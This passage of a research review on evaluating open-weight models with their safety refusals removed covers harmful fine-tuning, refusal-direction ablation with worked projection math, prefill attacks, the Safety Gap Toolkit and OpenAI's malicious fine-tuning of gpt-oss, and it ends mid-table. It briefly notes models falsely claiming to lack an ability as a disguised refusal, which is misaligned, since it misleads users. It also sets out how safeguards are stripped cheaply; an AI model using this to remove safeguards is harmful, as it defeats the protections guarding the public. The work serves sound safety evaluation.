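If a variant fine-tuned through a company's service completes a dangerous task, that is good evidence that the original model already had nearly all the knowledge required. Ten or even 340 assorted examples can hardly teach a model virology. Qi and colleagues argue similarly in their brief for Stanford HAI that fine-tuning seems to have revealed behavior rather than added it, since the altered models helped with tasks that were not in the training data. The argument is weaker if the training set is large or includes material on the dangerous subject. A success also shows what a customer could get from the service, even if the variant is a poor copy of the original.

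A failure is much harder to interpret. The evaluator can count leftover refusals, but other causes are hidden. If the company quietly added refusal examples to every customer's data, the tuned model would seem unusually resistant to harmful fine-tuning, even though someone who stole the weights to misuse the model would not face that obstacle. Filters that stay in place around the tuned model can also lower its score.

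The training may also have made the model worse at the task, especially if, like GPT-4 here, it learned to comply from the answers of a much weaker model. Supervised fine-tuning of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, might remove some of its reasoning along with its refusals. Google Cloud says its supervised fine-tuning leaves those steps out of the training, and it recommends reinforcement learning to customers who want to tune such a model without degrading its reasoning.

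Comparing the variant with the original on difficult harmless tasks would detect some of this damage. It would not reveal what the company did during training, so an outside evaluator has to rely on the company's answers about that.

Getting permission is another obstacle. Zhan and colleagues wrote some of their prompts to break each rule in OpenAI's usage policy, except the one on child sexual abuse material, and any dataset for anti-refusal training will contain similar prompts. Zhan and colleagues had OpenAI's cooperation, but an evaluator without it would risk losing access partway through. In practice, this gives the company considerable say over who tests its models this way.

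### Services that change or close

Results obtained through a service are also hard to reproduce. Qi and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, customers lost the ability to fine-tune that version in September 2024, less than a year after the paper appeared. OpenAI then scheduled all remaining fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on October 23, 2026. Researchers can still rerun the paper's Llama 2 experiments.

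The checks can also change. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer tuning GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses said the model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the same dataset and settings had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. An evaluator in the same position could easily have mistaken a change in the tests for a change in the model.

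By late 2026, fine-tuning through a service had become a poor way to study the most capable closed models. OpenAI is winding down its self-service program. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, in July cut off those who were not actively using a tuned model, and will end new training jobs for everyone else on January 6, 2027. It gave no reason in its notice of the changes. The models on offer were already old. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, which date from April 2025. GPT-4.1 and its tuned versions will shut down on January 14, 2027.

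Microsoft still offered reinforcement fine-tuning of two OpenAI reasoning models in June 2026. Any customer could tune o4-mini, but only invited customers could tune GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

Google is moving the other way. It offers supervised, preference-based and reinforcement fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026. That was 11 weeks after the model came out. By then Google had released the more capable Gemini 4 Argon, and its announcement of that model did not mention fine-tuning. So even on the most open of these services, an outside evaluator may have to wait months after a model's release to fine-tune it, which is too late to influence the decision to release it.

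Companies increasingly give vetted users a less restricted model instead. Google Cloud offers approved customers a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive security work, and some developers train helpful-only variants and give them to evaluators.

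## How refusal is stored, and removing it without training

Harmful fine-tuning needs so few examples because refusing depends on a small part of what a chat model computes. In 2024, researchers found they could delete much of that part directly, without training the model.

### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B). Each layer of the network adds to these numbers, and their final values determine the next token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in the numbers, and some directions correspond to recognizable features of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

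Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the few formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on other instructions and, for each model, kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

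Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, it replied that the information could be dangerous. Deleting the direction made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions answer most of them. The deletion did more than block stock refusal phrases, because the altered Llama 3 8B could still write one on request.

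### Deleting a direction in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activation at each token were just two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for harmless prompts and (1, 7) for harmful ones. The difference is r = (1, 7) − (4, 3) = (−3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (−0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction.

To delete the direction from an activation x, compute how far x extends along r̂ and subtract that much:

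x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For the harmful average, x · r̂ = 1 × (−0.6) + 7 × 0.8 = 5, so x′ = (1, 7) − 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3), which is exactly the harmless average. The harmless average doesn't move because 4 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0.8 = 0, though in a real model it would usually move a little. A single harmful prompt at (5, 10) moves to (8, 6). It loses its component along r̂ and keeps the component at right angles to r̂, which might include the topic of the request. The example exaggerates the loss because it removes one of two dimensions, while Llama 3 8B loses one of 4,096.

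Subtracting r itself from every activation can also stop refusals, but this disturbs ordinary prompts more. In the example, it would move the harmless average from (4, 3) to (7, −1), where harmless prompts do not normally fall.

Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction at every layer and every token. They also proved that a single edit to the weights, which prevents any layer from writing along the direction, has exactly the same effect. The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run. They estimated that the computation costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The method requires harmful questions but no harmful answers, which are the more laborious part of a fine-tuning dataset.

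### Ablation and fine-tuning on the same model

To compare refusal ablation with fine-tuning, Arditi and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on 243 harmful instructions and compliant answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, which seldom refuses. Training took about ten minutes on one GPU.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refusals | Unsafe answers | Loss on web text | Loss on the original model's answers |
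|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 3% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Direction deleted | 1% | 85% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Direction subtracted | 1% | 84% | 2.469 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned | 0% | 92% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On answers that the original model had written to harmless instructions, deleting the direction raised the loss by 0.018, which means the altered model gave each token about 2% less probability on average. After fine-tuning, the drop was about 7.5%.

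Ablation therefore left this model closer to the original than fine-tuning did. But the extra change from fine-tuning isn't necessarily damage, since the fine-tuned model's loss on Alpaca fell from 1.912 to 1.626. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Mistral's answers resemble Alpaca's, in which case the model had partly picked up another model's style. Loss is also a crude measure of ability, because most tokens are easy to predict and a model could predict them well but still fail a long task. FAR.AI later compared the two methods on much larger models.

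Fine-tuning produced slightly more unsafe answers (92% against 85%), but the difference is small for a test of about 100 prompts. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. When the researchers asked an ablated Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave instructions for mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is roughly the recipe for a bath bomb.

For some models, the results depended heavily on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the ablated Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time with no system prompt and 4.4% of the time with Meta's default one, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. The same prompt had little effect on the ablated Qwen models. Someone who has the weights can leave the system prompt out, so an evaluator who kept it would have greatly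 overestimated how well Llama 2's refusals withstand ablation.

### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that so little training undoes refusals because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Given the same 330 harmful instructions as in Qi's earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, Llama 2-Chat 7B opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

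Even a base model usually continues with a refusal after such an opening. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 16.4% when the researchers began its reply with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training only needed to make the opening more likely.

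The researchers then compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so a chat model behaves rather like its base model once it is past the opening. When the researchers supplied the first words of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

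Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start by giving harmful instructions and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of a response most, because that is where the compliant examples mainly conflict with the chat model's predictions. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

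Developers can make refusals deeper than this. Qi and colleagues did so by adding training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method, which presents the training data in stages. It suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. Both methods make it harder for a user to get a harmful answer by supplying its opening words. They are less likely to stop a determined fine-tuner, who can train the model on every token of a harmful answer.

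This account fits well with the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues measured the direction at the tokens just before the reply, where the model computes its first word.

### Where a few harmful examples act

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues examined what fine-tuning on a few harmful examples changes inside a model. They used LoRA to train six open chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on up to 100 examples. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before training and none after training on 100 examples.

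The researchers first checked whether the altered models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the altered version. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe scored the harmful one higher 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Part of this could come from vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 84%, but the probe did better than the word-counting classifier in 67 of 72 cases.

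Probes worked almost as well on base models that had never had safety training. A model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, and harmful fine-tuning mostly leaves it in place.

Lee and colleagues next looked for the layers where the damage occurs. They ran the original and altered models on the same text and replaced the altered model's activations with the original's, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, doing this at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, while doing it at layer 15 brought refusals back to between 77% and 91%.

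Protecting the layers up to this point did not protect refusals. When the researchers froze Llama's first 18 layers and repeated the fine-tuning, the model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and they now had to overwrite layer 27 or 28 to restore its refusals. Freezing failed on the other five models too. In a separate test, training only the first four layers cut refusals to 32% or less on all six models. Refusal apparently depends on a sequence of steps through the network, and fine-tuning can disrupt that sequence at many points.

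Freezing did help when the dataset was very small. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama refused about as often as the original, but by 25 examples this protection had collapsed. Freezing also made some answers less harmful even where refusals disappeared. OLMo 2 13B, for example, gave unsafe answers to between 23% and 63% of requests with its early layers frozen, compared with 89% to 95% without freezing. Across the six models, many of the safe replies repeated the request and said it was illegal or unethical, without using any standard refusal phrase. An evaluator who counts refusals by searching for such phrases would wrongly record these replies as compliance.

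The change that removes refusals can also be very simple, though further training can spread it more widely. After short training runs on four of the models, Lee and colleagues deleted the two strongest directions from each matrix of weight changes, and refusals returned to between 76% and 100%. After longer training that altered more of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, the same deletion recovered only about a third of the original refusal rate.

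### Where one direction is too simple

The evidence so far suggests that recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate, and that fine-tuning mainly disrupts refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) similarly found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different tokens of the prompt. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

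Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know exactly what their direction represents, and that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. An evaluator who deletes a model's representation of danger could affect more than the model's willingness to answer.

Refusal also depends on more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests that models decline. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete or required abilities the model lacks. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

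Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mostly affected how they worded the refusals. Removing a direction was more selective. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets worked much better, turning 70% to 87% of all refusals into answers. Joad and colleagues studied only three models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, but their results suggest that ablation based on openly harmful prompts could miss disguised refusals, such as a false claim that the model lacks an ability.

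Fine-tuning can also alter more than ablation does. Lee and colleagues measured the difference between models' activations before and after harmful fine-tuning, then added back only its strongest single component. In OLMo 2 13B, this recovered 89% to 100% of the refusals recovered by restoring the original activations in full. The figure was at most 39% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 21% in Yi 1.5 9B. Restoring one direction therefore often fails to repair a fine-tuned model, even though deleting one direction can stop a model from refusing. Ablated and fine-tuned variants of the same model may not be interchangeable.

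### What fine-tuning undoes

Some base models already refuse harmful requests, so harmful fine-tuning may do more than return a chat model to its earlier state. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues took the refusal directions from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B and applied them to the base versions. These were the only two base models in which ablating the direction removed refusals, and adding it made them refuse over 88% of harmful requests. In these two models, safety training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

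In LLaMA 1, by contrast, a direction from the base model did not remove the refusals of its chat version, Vicuna, though a direction from Vicuna did. Chat training had apparently given Vicuna a new way of refusing. The base model's refusals were often short claims that it did not understand or could not do the task.

Harmful fine-tuning probably does more than undo safety training. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test instructions, while the chat model did so for 87.9% of the same instructions after six fine-tuning updates. Refusals don't account for the whole gap, because base models also follow instructions poorly. But if fine-tuning had only reversed the safety training, the fine-tuned model should comply no more often than the base model. A helpful-only variant is better understood as a new model that has the chat model's skill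 at following instructions and refuses less than either the base or the chat model.

### Thousands of ablated models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 ablated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News. The story also cites research from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, which found that ablated models outnumbered those uncensored by other methods.

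*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but that includes any model labelled "uncensored", so it doesn't show that the number of ablated models was still growing. Both figures also count uploads, and people often upload several copies of one altered model in different formats, so the number of distinct models is probably much smaller.

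Ablation no longer takes expertise. Financial Times journalists used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's developer told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. One company now sells access to ablated models through a web browser, so users don't need suitable hardware of their own, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

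An evaluator should therefore give refusals almost no weight as protection against deliberate misuse of an open-weight model. Someone intent on misuse can download a version that somebody else has altered, so the relevant compliance rate is that of the best altered version available, which is likely close to 100%. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark that found almost no working safeguards in ablated models. Refusals can still deter casual users who stay with the official version.

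Google called ablation "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch. Ablation makes it easy to include versions without refusals in those evaluations. A developer can test an ablated variant alongside a fine-tuned one. If only one completes a dangerous task, the other's failure is weak evidence of the original model's limits.

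## The Safety Gap Toolkit: one family from 1 to 405 billion parameters

In 2025, the public reports of leading open-weight developers gave little sign that they tested their models with the refusals removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. The toolkit itself, which FAR.AI released as open-source software that July, runs the same tests on a model before and after removing its refusals. It removes them with harmful fine-tuning and refusal ablation, which earlier researchers had developed to show how weak refusals were.

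Dombrowski and colleagues tried the toolkit on Meta's Llama 3 chat models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. This range let them test whether larger models become more dangerous once their refusals are gone. The Llama models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so they differ in more than size.

### Five versions of each model

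The researchers compared each original model with up to four altered versions. They made one by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and another by refusal ablation. They fine-tuned the other two on 50 and 1,000 examples from a public dataset, filtered to keep only safe answers. These last two simulate what happens when a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens its refusals.

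The dataset described as "harmless" includes some harmful requests, many of which are answered with explicit refusals, so training on it partly taught the models to refuse.

The 405B model was too large for the toolkit to alter on the team's eight GPUs, so the team fine-tuned a compressed copy with separate code. They failed to make a good ablated version.

### Knowledge, compliance and quality

To measure knowledge, the toolkit uses the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP and records whichever of the four answer letters the model finds most probable, so refusals don't lower the score. Suppose a model gives 90% to "I", as in "I can't help with that", 6% to B and 1% to each of the other letters. It would almost certainly refuse if it wrote out a response, but the toolkit compares only the four letters and records B.

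This precaution may seldom be needed, because asking for a letter already suppresses most refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 WMDP questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly as multiple choice but usually refused without the options. When given the question and options but no format instruction, the model still gave about a 50% probability to "I" as its first word. Instructing it to reply with a single letter cut that to about 5%.

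The toolkit's accuracy figures may be somewhat low because they are based on letter probabilities rather than written answers. *My Answer is C*, a study of earlier chat models, found that the most probable first letter often differed from the answer the model went on to write, and describes the method as especially unreliable where refusals are likely. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the written answers were also more accurate than the first letters.

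To measure compliance, the researchers wanted requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, since existing sets such as AdvBench mostly cover ordinary crime. They had a language model generate open-ended questions and discarded any that a safety classifier rated safe. This left 1,111 questions, 283 of them about biological weapons. StrongREJECT, a language-model grader, then judged whether each reply complied.

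FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, instead describes the biology questions as rephrased WMDP questions. Whichever account is right, the requests are far more alarming than a typical WMDP question. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all of them, but it refused only about 10% of the time when Epifantsev and colleagues gave it the whole of WMDP in open-ended form. The toolkit therefore measures knowledge and compliance on different kinds of questions.

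The last measurement checks whether the model has been damaged. Each model answers 100 harmless trivia questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rates the quality of the answers. According to FAR.AI's summary, the rating does not depend on whether the answers are true, so it is closer to a test of coherent writing than of general knowledge.

### What removal changed in Llama 3

Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose with size, from 57% for the original 1B model to 85% for the 405B. Removing refusals hardly affected it. None of the altered models in the table below scored more than one percentage point above or below its original. Compliance with the biology requests changed enormously:

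| Model | Original | 51 harmful examples | 50 harmless examples | 1,000 harmless examples | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 34% | 26% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 64% | 66% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 74% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 77% | 66% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 60% | 77% | No result |

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. The 70B model is the exception, and its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, complied with 39%. In their summary, Dombrowski and colleagues put compliance after removal at up to 95%, but their detailed results for the ablated 8B and 70B models are higher.

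Ablation worked better than fine-tuning at every size with results for both. After fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples, the models still refused or otherwise failed to comply with at least a fifth of the requests. Asif and Amiri found similar results with 10 examples.

More surprisingly, the 8B model complied with 86% of the requests after training on 1,000 harmless examples with safe answers, many of them refusals. That is more than after the harmful training. Qi and colleagues had already seen refusals weaken after training on ordinary instructions, but here they weakened even though the training data included refusals. The smaller differences between columns deserve less attention because each fine-tuned figure comes from a single altered model, and a different random seed could have shifted it noticeably, as Fraser and colleagues found with their models.

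Fine-tuning also made the trivia answers worse. After fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples, the 8B model's quality rating fell from 93% to 70%, while its WMDP accuracy stayed at 73%. An evaluator using only multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the typical loss as 10 to 30 percentage points, shrinking as models get larger. In their detailed Llama results, losses range from 5 to 23 points, and all three fine-tuned 405B models lost 5 to 8. With only 100 trivia questions, a loss of 5 points could be partly noise. Ablation changed the Llama ratings by at most 2 points.

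The style of the harmful training answers may explain some of the loss in quality. In the samples shown in the paper, the assistant agrees to help and then asks the user for more details, but gives little information. A model that picked up this habit would answer trivia questions poorly. This style can't be the whole explanation, because training on the harmless examples lowered quality too.

### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

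The direct way to measure dangerous capability would be to give a model realistic high-risk requests and compare its replies with experts' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that did this, and thought publishing one could be a serious security risk. They instead estimated effective dangerous capability by multiplying WMDP accuracy by compliance rate.

In round numbers, a model near the top of the Llama range might get 85% of WMDP right and, with its refusals removed, comply with 95% of harmful requests. It would score 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. With its refusals intact, it might comply with 5% and score 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.77. All of it comes from compliance, since accuracy is the same in both cases.

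The measured biology results give these products:

| Model | Original | 51 harmful examples | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | No result |

The scores after removal of safety training rise steadily with model size, while the original models' scores do not. This is the study's strongest argument for testing altered models, because someone who tested only the originals would see almost no difference between the 1B and 405B models.

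Dombrowski and colleagues also conclude that the safety gap widens with model size. The gap is wider for the largest model than for the smallest, but it doesn't grow at every step. With ablation, it falls from 0.73 for the 8B model to 0.66 for the 70B, because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests and so had less refusal to remove. A small gap can therefore mean either weak safeguards or weak abilities, and for an open-weight model the score after the safeguards are removed is more useful than the gap.

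Even that number depends on how well the evaluator removed the refusals. The fine-tuned 405B model has more knowledge than the ablated 70B model but scores lower, 0.68 against 0.81. If ablation had worked on the 405B model and raised its compliance to 99%, the model would have scored 0.84. An evaluator with several altered versions of a model should use the highest score and be wary of ranking models altered by different methods.

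Part of the rise with size may also come from the grader. Between the ablated 1B and 70B models, the product roughly doubles, with higher compliance contributing about as much as higher accuracy. But a small model may score low on compliance without refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain that StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 to 1 and that the score also reflects how specific and convincing the reply is. After harmful alterations, their smallest Qwen3 base model refused about as often as the 8B version (12% against 10%) but scored lower for harmfulness (0.76 against 0.84), mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. If the toolkit's compliance rates use the same scores, a small model's lack of ability lowers its product twice, through both compliance and accuracy.

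### Qwen 2.5

The smaller Qwen models had few refusals to remove. The original 0.5B and 1.5B models complied with about three quarters of the biology requests, compared with about a fifth for the 32B and 72B models. Multiplying the compliance rate by accuracy gives 0.38 for the smallest model and 0.18 for the largest. An evaluation of only the original versions would therefore make the 72B model look less than half as dangerous as the 0.5B model.

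Ablation reversed the order, raising the 72B model's compliance to 98% and its score to 0.82. That is a gap of about 0.65, compared with about 0.10 for the 1.5B model. The widening gap in this family is therefore due in large part to the larger original models being better at refusing, as well as to their greater knowledge.

The toolkit failed on the 0.5B model. The researchers could not find a direction that controlled refusals without also disturbing the answers to harmless requests, so they had no ablated version. Harmful fine-tuning reduced the model's compliance from 74% to 51% and its biology accuracy from 51% to 45%. The calculated safety gap is therefore negative, which reflects the training more than the model's safeguards.

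Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples was more effective on the larger Qwen models than on Llama, with compliance between 92% and 98% for the 7B, 32B and 72B models. But fine-tuning on the 1,000 harmless examples lowered the 32B and 72B models' accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by 8 and 9 percentage points.

### A model that guesses and always complies

A model with no knowledge that picks one of the four letters at random and complies with every request would score 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, well above the original Llama 3.3 70B's 0.15. It would not be more dangerous, because its answers to open questions would be worthless.

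A simple correction is to subtract 0.25 from accuracy and divide by 0.75, so that a model that only guesses scores zero. Among the models given harmful fine-tuning, this lowers the 405B model's score slightly, from 0.68 to 0.64, and the 1B model's from 0.33 to about 0.25. The correction widens the gap between them, so the toolkit's uncorrected score probably understates how much size matters.

A model without the relevant knowledge can do better than guessing at random. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. A model that always complied and chose the longest option would score 0.42, more than the fine-tuned 1B Llama. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that three models could answer 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly without seeing the question.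 Some of the accuracy in these results therefore comes from skill at multiple-choice tests.

The product also assumes that skill on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes its questions as "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous information, and its developers removed sensitive material. A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still fail at the dangerous step. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overstates what models can do if they are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

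Epifantsev and colleagues found some support for a narrower version of the assumption. They sorted WMDP questions by how often a model refused them in open-ended form, then compared its multiple-choice accuracy across the groups. Accuracy was about the same on questions the model usually refused as on those it never refused. Multiplying the two rates requires that refusals not fall mainly on questions the model would have got wrong, and this result suggests that they don't. But the study tested only two models of about 8 billion parameters and used only WMDP questions, so it can't show that a model would be equally accurate on requests for actual weapons instructions.

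The toolkit's compliance questions come without reference answers, so the grader could not check whether the replies were correct. A score of 0.81 therefore does not mean that the ablated 70B model would answer 81% of dangerous requests correctly. The product is better suited to comparing versions of one model, where the same flaws affect both scores. Large changes like the one from 0.15 to 0.81 are convincing evidence that refusals were hiding capability, but small differences between models mean little.

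### Better safeguards and stronger attacks

Dombrowski and colleagues note that they studied only two model families. They also note that the models had fairly ordinary safety training, so the gap might be smaller for models built to resist tampering. FAR.AI's summary adds that the toolkit supports only two ways of removing refusals, that its datasets are small, and that it is designed for chat models.

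Later work has partly answered the question about resistant models. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with defenses against attacks of this kind. They found at least one alteration to every model that made it give highly harmful answers while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The kinds of defense available so far would probably not change the toolkit's conclusions much.

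A safeguard that removes knowledge could change them. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. If an evaluator removed the refusals from a model like this, compliance would rise but accuracy would stay near the guessing level, so the corrected product of the two would stay near zero. The toolkit can therefore distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it but refuses to answer. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which a WMDP question asked on its own would not reveal.

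The toolkit also leaves out much of what a capable attacker might do. Its harmful training set teaches the model to comply but isn't meant to improve its biology or hacking skills, and its tests consist of single questions without tools or follow-up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analyzing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. An attacker could train the model on specialist material as well as on compliance, and so raise its accuracy, which barely changed in the toolkit's tests.

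## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published a test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with 117 billion parameters. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to comply with harmful requests and then trained it further in biology and hacking, to estimate the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model once anyone could download it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

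OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the altered model would be much more dangerous than the open-weight models already available. It concluded that the answer to both questions was no, and released the model.

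### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They also assumed the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

This attacker is far stronger than those in earlier experiments, such as the one by Lermen and colleagues, which had a budget of under $200. The attacker's budget may even be comparable to the computing cost of training the original model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The attacker mainly lacks the expertise to build such a model.

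OpenAI played the attacker itself and used the training system behind its own reasoning models, which gave it capabilities few outsiders could match. But the scenario left out some actors with more resources. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

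### Training for compliance, then for skill

In the first stage, anti-refusal training, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and refusals fell to nearly 0%. This removed refusals more thoroughly than FAR.AI did with 51 harmful examples. With light tuning of the training settings, the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, GPQA is multiple-choice, so it has the same limits as MMLU.

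In the second stage, OpenAI trained separate versions for biology and hacking. It trained the biology version to search the web as it reasoned, because browsing had substantially improved earlier models' scores on biology tests. The training data combined public and internal biology questions with lab protocols into which another model had inserted errors. OpenAI added the protocols because early experiments showed that the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding such errors. The public data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of this version.

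The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model had a web browser and a terminal with standard security tools. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### Biology: one test where refusals hid everything

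OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The expert baselines in this table come from its model card and from Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
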